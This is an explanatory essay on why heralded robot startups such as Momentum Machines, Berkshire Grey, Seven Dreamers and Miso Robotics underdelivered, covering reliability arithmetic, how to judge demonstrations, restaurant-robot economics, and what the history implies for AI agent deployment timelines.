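# Why heralded robot startups underdelivered, and what that says about AI timelines

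## The robot ventures, what they promised and the question they raise

Since about 2012, investors have put large sums into companies that promised robots for work people still do by hand, such as cooking fast food, picking items for warehouse orders and doing housework. Most of those companies closed, moved into another business or stayed far smaller than they had planned. Colossus, a business publication, estimates in its investor research that US companies taking robots into new markets raised $26 billion in venture funding over a decade and made "little real progress past pilot testing". By its count, only the industrial arm and the robot vacuum cleaner had reached broad commercial use.

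People now cite this history in a debate about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI systems will gain particular abilities and when those abilities will change the economy. AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on their own, also look impressive in their makers' demonstrations. If robots took far longer to become useful than their demonstrations suggested, perhaps AI agents will too. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is among those who have long warned that deployment is slow.

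### Three promises

The best-known restaurant promise came from Momentum Machines, a San Francisco startup. Its prototype was a miniature assembly line in which one conveyor carried beef patties through a gas grill, another dropped lettuce, tomato, onion and pickles onto a bun, and the machine wrapped the finished burger in paper. It became known for making 400 made-to-order hamburgers an hour, the figure the World Economic Forum's *This robot powered restaurant is edging human workers out of a job* gives for the 2012 machine. Foodbeast's *Will This Burger Making Robot Change the Food Service Industry Forever?* (2012) gives an "anticipated output" of about 360. At least the lower figure was a target rather than a measurement, since the company was still working towards a functional demonstration model.

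Xconomy's *Hamburgers, Coffee, Guitars, and Cars* gives an eyewitness account of the demonstration on 6 June 2012, in which the prototype grilled, assembled and wrapped a burger within minutes. Alexandros Vardakostas, the co-founder, said the device was not meant to make kitchen workers more efficient but to "completely obviate them", and the company said it would save each restaurant up to $90,000 a year. According to Xconomy, the company planned to have machines in five hamburger restaurants in 2013 and 1,500 by 2017.

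The clearest promise about warehouse robots was a set of revenue forecasts from Berkshire Grey, a Massachusetts company founded in 2013. It sold robot arms that pick goods, mobile robots that carry them and the software that coordinates both. In February 2021, when it was about to go public by merging with a listed shell company, Berkshire Grey (2021) told investors that revenue would rise from $35 million in 2020 to $119 million in 2022 and $927 million in 2025. The company said one of its systems matched the throughput of eight manual pickers, was more than 99% accurate and paid for itself in two to three years. It also said the systems worked as soon as they were installed, without "years of learning or training".

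In October 2015, the Tokyo company Seven Dreamers unveiled Laundroid, a laundry-folding cabinet for the home. The prototype could tell shirts, pants, skirts and towels apart, and took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to fold one T-shirt. According to *Meet Laundroid* (Chikushi, 2015), the company planned to release a home model in 2017, a model for hospitals and nursing homes in 2018, a machine that also washed and dried in 2019, and by 2020 a version built into the house that would return clean clothes to the right person's closet.

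A venture "underdelivered" if it closed, changed its business or stayed far below the scale it had announced. Seven Dreamers, Momentum Machines and Berkshire Grey all qualify. Seven Dreamers had received more than ¥10 billion in funding when it filed for bankruptcy in April 2019, before Laundroid had gone on sale (The Japan Times, 2019). Momentum Machines, which later renamed itself Creator, had two machines in a single restaurant when MPR News visited for *Fad or the future?* (2018). Berkshire Grey came closer to its announced scale, but it reported 2022 revenue of a little over half of what it had forecast for that year, and a net loss of $102.8 million (*Revenue of $66 Million for Full Year 2022 Meets Full Year Outlook*, 2023). Its 2021 merger had priced its shares at $10, and in March 2023 the investment group SoftBank agreed to buy the shares it did not already own at $1.40 (Berkshire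 Grey, 2023).

Judging each company by its own promises has a weakness, because founders who are raising money have good reason to promise a lot. Missing a target pitched to investors is therefore weaker evidence about a technology than missing a disinterested forecast. Berkshire Grey's revenue grew 29% in 2022, and customers had by then ordered $265 million worth of its systems. So warehouses did want what it made, but much less of it and much later than the 2021 slides had assumed.

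Laundroid is harder to excuse in this way, because nobody could buy one. Demaitre (2019), in *Consumer robots still struggle as Laundroid maker Seven Dreamers files for bankruptcy*, described it as the latest failure in a continuing shakeout of consumer robot makers. Homes are still difficult for robots. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, praised the hands of 1X's home robot NEO but judged that it still needed reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores.

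### Demonstration, pilot, production

A demonstration shows a robot or AI system under conditions its makers chose. One example is the stage debut of Seven Dreamers' Laundroid at CEATEC, a Japanese technology fair. Engadget's *Meet the laundry-folding washing machine of our lazy-ass future* (2015) reports from the event that the machine took one freshly washed T-shirt and, some minutes later, produced it folded flat, though not quite crisply. The cabinet hid the mechanism, and the presentation blurred the folding with a mosaic filter. The machine could not yet handle socks. Engadget called the showing a success as far as it went, which seems fair, but Seven Dreamers had chosen the garment, the number of garments and what the audience could see.

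A pilot is real work for real users, limited in place, scope or time. Production deployment is routine paid use that meets the field's standards of safety and quality. Epoch AI, a research group, counts robots that deliver restaurant meals as pilots, even though they serve paying customers, because they run only in small zones of a handful of cities. Its examples of production include Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads cardboard boxes from containers in warehouses. Any warehouse operator can buy one.

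These distinctions come from a 2026 report in which Epoch AI placed fourteen tasks on a five-stage scale. Five of the tasks are industrial, six are household chores and three involve getting around. The researchers chose tasks that matter economically, that use skills likely to be useful elsewhere, and that companies had attempted often enough to leave evidence. For each task, they took whichever robot did it best, humanoid or not, and assessed its reliability, speed compared with a human, cost and operating constraints, and transfer, which is the ability to perform a learned task with new objects or in new places without retraining. They counted only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots now in use because they follow a fixed script or are controlled remotely by a person (teleoperation).

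| Stage | What it means | Tasks placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task, and the core abilities remain unproven even in controlled settings | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints, far from real-world use | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
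| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required abilities, with reasonable reliability, in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot | Robots do the task in the real world within a limited area or scope | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production | Robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value, and meet the field's safety and quality thresholds | Picking and placing varied items; maneuvering underwater |

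The stages are judgments based on uneven evidence, some of it from companies' own videos and success figures. For warehouse picking, Epoch AI relied on interviews with roboticists, who put reliability above 99%. It inferred the reliability of underwater robots from customers' years of continued use.

A task's stage also depends on how broadly it is defined. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, which looks much like production. Laundry is nevertheless rated "validated in lab", because the task covers T-shirts, trousers, sheets and sweaters, and no robot handles that range commercially. Cooking ranks so low partly because Epoch AI requires the robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. A machine that makes only burgers would not meet that requirement, and Momentum Machines never claimed that its machine would.

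The scale rates tasks rather than companies, so a venture can fail even if robots now perform the task it pursued. The clearest case is item picking, which robots such as Amazon's Vulcan arm now do in production. Berkshire Grey, which sold robotic picking, still missed its forecasts by a wide margin.

### Three kinds of date

Much confusion about timelines comes from asking when a machine "will be able to" do a job without distinguishing at least three dates. The capability date is when a machine can do the task at all. The deployment date is when machines do it routinely. The impact date is when the economy visibly changes as a result.

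The burger machine's capability date is June 2012, when a prototype made a burger in front of witnesses. Its deployment date is June 2018 at the earliest, when Fortune (2018) reported that the company's restaurant was due to open. Even that date is generous, because according to Tablehopper the restaurant began by serving lunch two days a week to people who had bought tickets in advance, which is a pilot by the definitions above. The impact date would be the year in which restaurants in general need noticeably fewer kitchen workers. Reuters' *Even With Rising Wages, Robot Revolution Skips Restaurants* (2016) gives National Restaurant Association figures that show slightly more workers per restaurant in 2015 than in 2001. The company had not yet sold a robot-made burger to a customer, so the figures do not test its machine, but they do provide a baseline for measuring any later fall.

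The company had planned for one year between capability and deployment, but the gap was six years. Even if everything had gone well, impact would have been some way off. The company estimated savings of $90,000 per restaurant and $9 billion nationwide, which implies about 100,000 restaurants, so 1,500 installations would have covered 1.5% of them. Someone who predicted in 2012 that a robot could make a decent hamburger was right, but anyone who predicted from the same evidence that fast-food employment would fall by 2017 was also forecasting deployment and impact, perhaps without noticing.

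### The argument

The case for expecting AI agents to repeat this pattern has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In robotics, impressive demonstrations came well before deployment, which was slow and in many cases never arrived.
2. The causes were unreliability, edge cases, the difficulty of integration, and cost.
3. AI agents face the same causes.
4. Therefore the effects of AI agents will come later than their demonstrations suggest.

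The causes in premise 2 need definitions because people use the words loosely. Reliability is commonly measured by the success rate, which is the share of attempts completed correctly without human help, or by the number of interventions, which is how often a person must step in to correct, reset or take over. An edge case is a rare situation that the system was not built or trained to handle. Integration cost is what it takes to make a system work with a site's existing layout, software, staff and rules. Cost in the wider sense means unit economics, which is what one installed machine earns or saves compared with what it costs to build, run and repair.

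Whether premise 1 holds depends on the reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how a new case will go. A list that starts from famous failures is almost guaranteed to support the premise because of how the cases were chosen, but including robot vacuums and warehouse carts may change the result.

Premise 2 is a causal claim, and there are other possible explanations for the failures. SPACInsider links the fall in Berkshire Grey's share price to a market that had turned against technology companies over inflation and interest rates. The Spoon reported that Creator's only restaurant closed during the pandemic. If money and bad luck explain most of the failures, we can learn little from them about other technologies, but the lesson could carry over if the robots struggled with the work itself, such as handling an unusual item or working in a kitchen they hadn't been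 trained for.

Premise 3 is an analogy, and most of the disagreement is likely to be about it. An AI agent that runs as software has no gripper that can slip, and copying it does not require a factory. But it still has to handle requests its developers did not foresee and fit into organisations built by and for people. How far the causes of the robot ventures' problems apply to such agents is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for each cause.

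The conclusion applies to when AI will be deployed and have an impact, but not to when it will become capable, so a person can accept the whole argument and still expect AI agents to be able to do most office work very soon. The conclusion also doesn't specify how long the delay will be. It would be true whether the delay was six months or fifteen years, though the two would call for very different preparations.

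## How reliable a robot must be, and what a demonstration can prove

A robot saves labour only if people spend less time keeping it running than they would have spent doing the work themselves. That upkeep time depends heavily on the robot's success rate. Seemingly trivial differences in that rate have large effects in a warehouse, but they are very hard to see in a video.

### The attendant's workload

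Suppose a robot makes n attempts an hour and completes a share p of them correctly without help. It then fails n(1 − p) times an hour. If a person needs m minutes to put each failure right, the robot needs this much help:

human minutes per robot-hour = n(1 − p)m

A picking robot might make 300 attempts an hour, and an attendant might need two minutes to walk over, clear a jam and restart it.

| Success rate | Failures an hour | Minutes of help an hour | Robots one attendant can serve |
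|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 60 | 1 |
| 95% | 15 | 30 | 2 |
| 99% | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 100 |

At 90% reliability, a robot needs a full-time attendant, who could do the picking instead. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% lets one person look after ten times as many robots. Epoch AI reports reliability "above 99%" for warehouse picking, which could be as high as 99.9%. Wage bills would be very different at 99% and 99.9%, which limits what we can conclude from that figure.

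The last column overstates how many robots one attendant can handle. Failures come at random, so an attendant with no spare minutes will often leave one robot waiting while fixing another. If the attendant should be free half the time, the numbers in the bottom three rows fall to 1, 5 and 50 robots. Stops also reduce output. A robot that takes 12 seconds per attempt and stands still during each two-minute fix makes only 200 attempts an hour at a 95% success rate, instead of 300.

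a16z's *The physical AI deployment gap*, an essay from a venture capital firm, makes the same argument about attendants but understates the problem. It has a robot at 95% failing 50 times a day over "thousands of picks", when 50 failures would correspond to just 1,000 picks. At 300 attempts an hour, an eight-hour shift produces 120 failures.

Shortening m also reduces the workload. Plus One Robotics, which sells parcel-handling robots, does this with remote helpers. When the software is stuck, it sends a request to a helper, who typically answers within seconds, according to the company's account in Vision Systems Design's *AI-Driven Robots Handle High-Speed Logistics Sorting and Depalletizing*. If a fix takes ten seconds, a robot at 95% needs 2.5 minutes of help an hour, less than half of what the 99% robot in the table needs. But remote help is still an intervention, and it only works for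 problems that a person can solve by telling the robot what to do next. If a parcel falls on the floor, somebody has to walk over and pick it up.

A robot can be less reliable at slow work because n, the number of attempts an hour, is small. Two humanoid robots made by Figure, a Californian company, spent 11 months loading sheet metal into a welding fixture at BMW's plant in South Carolina. They loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). Each load had three parts, so the robots averaged about 24 loads an hour. If 99% of loads succeeded and each failure took two minutes to fix, they would need about half a minute of help an hour.

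The targets for this pilot were nevertheless strict. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists three: a full cycle in 84 seconds, correct placement in more than 99% of cycles per shift, and no human interventions. Over a ten-hour shift, 99% would allow about two bad loads. An attendant's wages could not justify a target of zero interventions. Figure probably chose it because a stopped welding station holds up everything behind it. The formula leaves out that cost, as well as the costs of broken goods and injuries. When a failure does damage as well as taking up someone's time, the required success rate is higher than the workload alone would suggest.

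### Jobs with many steps

The formula treats each attempt as separate, which suits picking and sorting, where one dropped item does not spoil the next. In cooking or assembly, an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. If a job has 20 steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the job, then the whole job succeeds with probability p^20. That is about 82% when p is 99%, and about 36% when p is 95%. To finish 99% of its jobs, the robot would need a success rate of about 99.95% on every step.

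This is why a robot may perform each step of a job impressively and still be far from able to do the whole job. But the calculation underestimates any robot that can notice and repair its own mistakes. If it repairs a share r of them, its effective success rate per step rises from p to p + r(1 − p). A robot at 95% that repairs four in five of its errors is effectively at 99%, and its chance of finishing the 20-step job rises from 36% to 82%. Better recovery can therefore help as much as cutting first-attempt errors to a fifth.

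Figure's *Scaling Helix*, a technical account of the neural network that runs its package-sorting robot, describes giving the network a record of recent camera frames and body positions so that the robot can correct a failed grasp in mid-motion and avoid checking the same side of a package twice. However, recovering from an error such as dropping a shirt takes time, and some errors, such as burning a patty, can't be undone.

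### Failures that cluster

Real failures tend to cluster in cases that differ from what the robot saw in training, but everything so far assumes that every attempt is equally likely to fail. The a16z essay gives the example of a robot with a 95% success rate that fails half the time on the one case in ten that is unusual. Those failures make up the full 5%, so this robot never fails on ordinary cases.

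Its average success rate then depends on where it works. The same robot succeeds 99% of the time in a warehouse where 2% of items are unusual, and 85% of the time where 30% are. A single hour can also be much worse than the average. If a lorry brings only unusual items, the robot fails 150 of its next 300 attempts and needs 300 minutes of help, or five attendants working the full hour. A manager has to staff for that hour or accept a backlog.

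These numbers are illustrative, not measured, as is the essay's suggestion that a robot at 95% in the laboratory might drop to 60% in a warehouse because of different lighting, backgrounds and camera angles. At 60%, the robot in the table would need four attendants of its own, so even a much smaller drop would matter a great deal.

If failures cluster in unusual cases that people can identify in advance, they can send those cases to a human picker and leave the robot with work it does almost perfectly. Amazon's Vulcan arm does something close to this by calling for a person when it meets an item it cannot handle. Clustering also lets a robot finish more long jobs. A robot that succeeds at 95% of steps finishes only 36% of 20-step jobs if its failures are independent, but 95% if they all fall in the same 5% of jobs. A buyer therefore needs to know which cases fail and how common they are on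 its own site, which a single success rate doesn't show.

### What a failure-free run proves

If a robot's true success rate is p, its chance of completing N attempts in a row without a failure is p^N. When that chance is below 5%, a run of N successes is good evidence that the true rate is higher than p. Good evidence that a robot succeeds more than 99.9% of the time therefore requires about 3,000 successes in a row, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05.

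By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if a robot completes N attempts without failing, one can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than 3/N. So it takes about 300 attempts without a failure to support a claim of 99% reliability, 3,000 to support 99.9% and 30,000 to support 99.99%. If the robot fails once, supporting 99.9% takes about 4,700 attempts.

A robot that makes 300 attempts an hour can complete 3,000 in ten hours. Laundroid, at 3 minutes and 40 seconds a shirt, would have had to fold day and night for more than a week. A single successful attempt, like the one at its stage debut, rules out only success rates below 5% at the same level of confidence.

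The rule holds only if the attempts are independent and come from the same mix of cases as the real work. Three thousand attempts without a failure on one cardboard box support a claim of 99.9% reliability only for that box.

### Questions to ask of a demonstration

The rule also assumes that the observer sees every attempt, which is rarely true of a video made by the company selling the robot. These questions cover the main things that viewers cannot see:

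1. How many takes did the makers record, and what happened in the others? A robot that succeeds only one time in five has an 89% chance of producing at least one clean take in ten.
2. Does the video run at normal speed throughout? When the startup SkildAI showed a robot putting earphones into their charging case, the playback speed varied, and Epoch AI could only estimate that the robot was at least three times slower than a person.
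3. Who put things back between attempts? If someone returns every object to the same spot, the robot has skipped part of the job.
4. Did a person control the robot at any point, on or off camera?
5. What changed from one attempt to the next? a16z suggests asking what happens if someone moves the camera six inches to the left. Epoch AI noticed that a robot from the company Physical Intelligence turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that its makers had trained it on that particular lock.
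6. What did the makers count as a failure, and how many attempts lie behind the percentage?

Figure's one-hour video of package sorting does better on this list than most demonstrations. A humanoid robot turns each package on a conveyor so its barcode faces down for the scanner, then moves it to another belt. It handles cardboard boxes quickly and plastic mailers gently, flattening the mailers so the scanner can read their labels. The video has no cuts, so Figure could not have spliced together the best moments, though it could have chosen the best hour to show. Epoch AI put the robot's reliability at over 95% and noted that it sometimes struggled but recovered without long stoppages.

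An hour is long enough to make 95% a fair estimate for that scene, give or take two or three points, but too short to support 99.9%, even if the robot had made no mistakes. How much the remaining 5% matters depends on the answer to the last question on the list. A barcode that faces the wrong way doesn't cause a jam. If the package can go round again, m is close to zero and 95% may be good enough, but not if the package ends up in the wrong truck.

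Epoch AI judged the robot to be about four times slower than an average worker. A good human sorter takes about three seconds per package, so by that estimate the robot would take about 12 seconds, but Figure reports an average of 4.05. Figure's average may leave out pauses that an observer timing the whole hour would include.

Figure's headline numbers should also be read carefully. Its summary pairs 4.05 seconds with roughly 95% accuracy, but in its detailed results, the version of the network that reached 94.4% took 4.31 seconds. For the larger, faster version, Figure says only that accuracy stayed above 92%. An accuracy of 92% would mean 43% more misplaced labels than 94.4%.

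The video is weakest as evidence of transfer, meaning whether the robot can handle conditions the video doesn't show. Figure says its robot can manage boxes, plastic bags, padded envelopes and flat mailers, but Epoch AI saw no demonstration with package types or sizes other than those in the scene. Epoch AI also knew of no real-world deployment, although Figure uses the word "deployment" in its account. For these reasons, Epoch AI rated the task "validated in lab".

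### A run with "zero failures"

In May 2026 Figure livestreamed its newer robots sorting packages at its headquarters. It planned to stop after eight hours but kept going, and OODA Loop reported 88,000 packages in about 72 hours, or roughly one every three seconds. In a ten-hour contest on 17 May, an intern beat the robot by only 192 packages (Imperatrice, 2026, *C'est la dernière fois qu'un humain gagnera*). Whatever the true gap was in the earlier video, "four times slower" no longer describes Figure's robots at this task.

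Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, said early in the run that there had been "zero failures", but a "failure" here was evidently closer to a halt in the work than to a badly sorted package. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, which summarises reporting by Business Insider, describes packages that went onto the belt with the barcode the wrong way round and one that the robot knocked off the conveyor. Adcock explained that a stuck robot resets itself automatically and that a robot with a fault walks off for maintenance while another takes its place. OODA Loop reported that the stream was to continue until a robot physically broke down. Adcock's claim of zero failures therefore does not establish the success rate above 99.99% that 88,000 clean attempts would imply.

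The packages were also not a fair sample. An investor told Business Insider that the conveyor was a large loop carrying the same packages around repeatedly, so the 88,000 attempts involved a much smaller set of objects. The test is strong evidence about whether the hardware and software can keep running for three days, but it provides very little evidence about how the robot would handle unfamiliar packages.

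Some viewers suspected a person was controlling the robots remotely. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* reported doubts that the stream was fully real, and Adcock denied any teleoperation. His denial is plausible because a long unbroken broadcast is harder to fake than a short clip, but Jungco (2026), in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, pointed out that nobody had audited the run independently. The most useful missing number is the share of packages that left the robot's hands with the barcode facing down. Figure's robots became much faster and more durable after the one-hour video, but without that number we don't know whether they became more accurate.

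### The march of nines

A demonstration may show a robot working 90% or 95% of the time when a business needs 99.9%. The best-known estimate of how much work remains comes from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". The first nine is 90%, the second is 99% and the third is 99.9%, and each cuts failures tenfold. On this view, a robot that works 90% of the time is only a third of the way to 99.9%, even though it looks nine-tenths finished.

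Karpathy's evidence comes from experience with self-driving cars. Around 2014, Karpathy took a seemingly perfect drive around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car, but a product still took many years. In Karpathy's about five years at Tesla, the team got through "maybe three nines or two nines" of reliability, or roughly two years per nine. Karpathy was unsure of the count and limited the claim to work where mistakes have serious consequences.

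Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot makers iRobot and Rethink Robotics, expects much slower progress. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) proposes as a law that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after the laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten years for each further nine. This resembles Karpathy's rule, except that later nines take longer. If the demonstration worked 90% of the time, the first decade adds two nines and the next adds only one. Brooks's first decade also includes making the technology cheap and learning its limits, so it doesn't measure reliability alone.

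Both rules summarize experience from long careers, and neither comes with yearly failure rates. Figure has measured progress on a narrower task, package sorting. In about three months, the share of correctly placed labels rose from about 70% to about 95%. That cut errors about sixfold, where a full nine would be a tenfold cut. That progress is far faster than either rule would suggest. It came from better sensing and memory as well as more data, even as the packages got harder to sort.

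Adding data alone helped less. When Figure trained the same network on 60 hours of human demonstrations instead of 10, success rose from 88.2% to 94.4%. Six times the data therefore roughly halved the errors, from 11.8% to 5.6%. If that relationship continued, each tenfold cut in errors would take about 250 times as much data. Reaching 99.4% success would take around 15,000 hours of demonstrations, or seven or eight people working full time for a year. Figure, which Business Insider describes as valued near $40 billion, could easily afford that. Reaching 99.94% would take almost four million hours.

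This extrapolation goes far beyond the handful of measurements behind it, and a better network could make it obsolete, just as adding memory and force sensing improved on the previous version. But it suggests one way the march of nines could be too optimistic. Each nine takes the same effort only if new ideas or cheaper data keep making up for diminishing returns. The obvious source of cheap data is a fleet of robots that record their own work while customers pay for it, and a16z places much of its hope in such fleets. To build one, a company must first sell robots reliable enough that customers don't need an attendant for every one or two of them.

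## Restaurant robots and the cost of replacing kitchen labour

Restaurants have strong reasons to want robots. Full-service restaurants in the United States spend a median of 36.5% of sales on labour, and only 42% of US restaurants made a profit in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Wonder's Robot Cooks Circles Around Every Human on the Line* (2026). But a robot that cooks well can still lose money for the restaurant that rents it, because the restaurant saves wages only when it needs one fewer person for a whole shift.

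### The break-even condition

A kitchen robot pays for itself when:

fee + maintenance + attendant time + downtime < wages actually removed

The fee is the rent, or the purchase price spread over the machine's life. Attendant time covers loading, cleaning and clearing faults, so it grows with the failure rate. Downtime is the cost of calling in a person when the machine stops, plus any lost sales. The right-hand side includes only wages that the restaurant stops paying. A robot that saves a cook 20 minutes saves no wages if the cook still stays until the end of the shift.

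Flippy, a robot arm that works a restaurant's fry station, costs about $5,000 a month, according to *Meet your new robot fry cooks* (Rogelberg, 2026). Rich Hull, chief executive of its maker, Miso Robotics, called that "less than you would pay the equivalent human". The price comes to $60,000 a year, which would buy 3,000 hours of work at $20 an hour, the minimum wage for fast-food workers in California. That is a little over eight hours a day, so Flippy must replace at least one full shift every day of the year to cover its price.

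Suppose a restaurant is open 16 hours a day. In the five busiest hours, one person does nothing but fry. In the other 11, someone who also grills and packs orders spends 40% of their time frying. That adds up to 9.4 hours of frying a day. Hull says Flippy can handle 90% of fry-station labour, according to QSR Web's *Flippy maker Miso Robotics buys Zume IP to launch pizza automation* (2026), so it would do about 8.5 of those hours. That labour is worth $62,000 a year, slightly more than Miso's $60,000 fee. But the restaurant would save only $36,500 a year in wages, because it can do without the dedicated fry cook in the busiest hours but still needs someone to grill and pack in the quiet ones.

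The 90% figure may also be too high. Rogelberg reports a different claim, that the newest Flippy cuts staff's interactions with the machinery by 90%. A worker who interacts with the machinery a tenth as often may still spend time fetching frozen food and bagging fries.

The mismatch is worse for small tasks. Rogelberg describes a calculation by researchers at MIT, the Productivity Institute and IBM for a bakery that employs five workers at $48,000 a year each. Visual inspection takes up 6% of their work, so an AI system that took it over would save the bakery about $14,000 a year, much less than the system would cost. Even that estimate is optimistic, because 6% of an eight-hour day is only 29 minutes, and the bakery saves money only if it can cut all five bakers' paid hours by that much or employ fewer bakers.

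Robot makers reply that wages are only part of the benefit. In an offering circular for new shares, Miso Robotics (2026) estimates that one Flippy could improve a restaurant's margin by more than $100,000 a year by reducing labour, frying oil use and food waste and by speeding up service. Miso also says Flippy frees staff for more valuable jobs. That may be good for the staff, but the restaurant still pays their wages, so the gain has to come from extra sales, which are much harder to attribute to a robot than a reduction in paid hours.

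Hull also argues that restaurants cannot find enough workers. If nobody will take the frying job, the robot's value depends on the sales the restaurant would otherwise lose, which could far exceed a fry cook's pay. Some restaurants must be in this position, but fast-food and fast-casual restaurants employ about 2% more people than they did before the pandemic, so most are evidently managing to hire. Rogelberg says that replacing an hourly worker costs more than $2,700, so if Flippy prevented two departures a year, it would save the restaurant roughly one month's fee.

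### Miso Robotics

Miso began in 2016 with a robotic arm that flipped burgers. It soon moved to the fry station, after noticing that even busy restaurants cook modest numbers of burgers, while many serve fries with almost everything. Its Flippy robots work in real kitchens and had fried more than five million baskets of food by March 2026, according to Fast Casual's *Miso Robotics’ Flippy Fry Station robot surpasses 5M baskets* (2026).

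Miso has earned very little from its frying robots. The figures below come from its annual reports to the US securities regulator, Miso Robotics' *Form C-AR* (2025) and *Form C-AR* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $492,570 | $384,676 | $514,798 |
| Cost of goods sold | $1,254,846 | $1,625,972 | $1,426,907 |
| Cost per dollar of revenue | $2.55 | $4.23 | $2.77 |
| Net loss | $24.5 million | $20.9 million | $19.5 million |

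In 2025 Miso spent $2.77 on building, installing and servicing robots for every dollar it received from customers. Most of the improvement since 2024 is an accounting effect, because the 2024 costs included a $527,635 write-off of obsolete inventory. Without that write-off, the 2024 figure would have been $2.86.

Miso's small fleet makes each robot look expensive, because the company's cost of goods includes a share of its rent and staff time, costs that would grow more slowly than the fleet. Hull told Rogelberg that a Flippy arm cost $80,000 to produce five years ago and now costs 80% less, or about $16,000. A restaurant's fee would cover that in just over three months. If Hull is right, the cost of the arm is no longer the main obstacle to profit, and Miso needs a much larger fleet to spread its fixed costs.

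Miso Robotics had 14 robots at the end of 2025, down from the 17 it had reported two years earlier. Its circular describes the fry station as a potential "$4 billion revenue opportunity" for Miso alone. At $60,000 per robot per year, Miso would need about 67,000 robots to earn that much, nearly 5,000 times as many as it had. The company puts its target market at just over 100,000 American fast-food restaurants, so roughly two in three of them would have to rent one.

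In October 2023, according to Miso, White Castle said it intended to put Flippy in nearly a third of its roughly 350 restaurants, or about 115. At the end of 2025, White Castle and a much smaller customer, Insert Coin, had 14 Flippys between them. Miso warns investors that partners such as White Castle don't have to rent or buy any robots. A year earlier, Miso Robotics' *Offering Memorandum Part II of Offering Statement* (2025) gave the same warning and also named Jack in the Box, whose only Flippy left its restaurant that November.

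Miso has started five pilots, which have typically lasted about two years. The record of customers who later signed longer contracts is more revealing. CaliBurger, a burger chain that holds shares in Miso, ran Flippys in two restaurants for more than three years and removed both in December 2024. It may have had reasons unrelated to cost, and both robots predated the current model. Still, a restaurant should know after three years whether a robot saves it money, and CaliBurger had a financial interest in keeping the robots.

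Hull answers that the early versions of any new technology are experiments and "it's generally the third generation of anything that scales". The third Flippy arrived in 2025. Miso says it is half the size of its predecessor, twice as fast, far more reliable and 70% quicker to install, all of which would lower the costs in the break-even condition. The rule about third generations is much weaker evidence than the machine itself, because plenty of products fail in their third version and a company decides for itself what counts as a generation. A steep rise in installations would support Hull.

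Miso's revenue rose 34% in 2025, but it fell from $311,223 in the first six months to about $204,000 in the last six, while the company was rolling out its new model. A single contract can change sums this small considerably, so the fall doesn't prove much, but a successful launch would normally raise revenue.

News from 2026 is a little better. Miso says it has installed a Flippy in an NBA arena, and *Automation moves into the kitchen at Zesty Eatz in Great Falls* (Shores, 2026) reported in November that a Montana restaurant had bought automated kitchen equipment and had a Flippy at its fryers. In June, Miso told QSR Web that Flippys were active in seven states but declined to say how many there were. A company with a fast-growing fleet would probably want to publish the number.

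### Automating more than one station

If automating one station doesn't replace a whole job, a machine that replaces several stations should do better. Creator, formerly Momentum Machines, automated every step of making a hamburger. But its only restaurant had to cover the entire cost of developing the machine, and it closed before anyone could learn whether the promised savings were real.

Kernel, a vegan restaurant in Manhattan, built its kitchen around an industrial robot arm that prepared dishes. It closed within a year of opening and reopened as Counter Service, a sandwich shop that relies more on people. Rogelberg lists Kernel among the setbacks for kitchen automation, and the owners clearly decided they needed less of it. But they also changed the menu, so the robot may not have been what kept customers away.

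The best evidence comes from Spyce, a startup founded in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2015. Its machine, the Infinite Kitchen, moves bowls along a conveyor and drops in the ingredients each customer ordered. Sweetgreen, a chain that sells salads and warm bowls, bought Spyce in 2021 for about $70 million, according to Restaurant Business' *Sweetgreen completes sale of Spyce robotics business to Wonder*. Sweetgreen opened its first automated restaurants in 2023.

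Before then, Sweetgreen expected the technology to cut labour costs in half, Restaurant Business reported. This was always unlikely, because an analyst at the investment bank William Blair put assembly at roughly half of Sweetgreen's variable labour, so the machine could halve labour costs only if it replaced everyone on the assembly line. People still add herbs and avocado at the end of the conveyor, and the restaurant gained a new job, a host who helps customers, according to Nation's Restaurant News. The first automated restaurant hired a third fewer people than a comparable new one, QSR Magazine reported. If that reduction came entirely from assembly, the machine removed about two-thirds of the assembly work.

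That is still a large saving, bigger than any Miso's customers have reported. The Infinite Kitchen replaces a line that several people staff at once, so cutting the work by two-thirds removes whole shifts.

#### How long the Infinite Kitchen takes to pay for itself

The machine adds $450,000 to $500,000 to the cost of a restaurant, according to Restaurant Dive, and Fortune (2024) also gives $500,000 for development and installation. In return, automated restaurants spent at least 7 percentage points less of their sales on labour than conventional ones, and another point less on ingredients, according to NACS's *Sweetgreen to Expand its Tech-Centric, Automated Kitchens*. Payback time is then:

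installation cost ÷ (annual sales × saving as a share of sales)

Sweetgreen said its new restaurants were averaging about $2.8 million in first-year sales. Saving seven per cent of that on labour would come to $196,000 a year, enough to repay $500,000 in about two and a half years. Including the saving on ingredients would shorten this to 2.2 years.

| Annual sales | Years to repay $500,000 if the saving is 4 points | 7 points | 8 points |
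|---|---|---|---|
| $2.0 million | 6.3 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| $2.8 million | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
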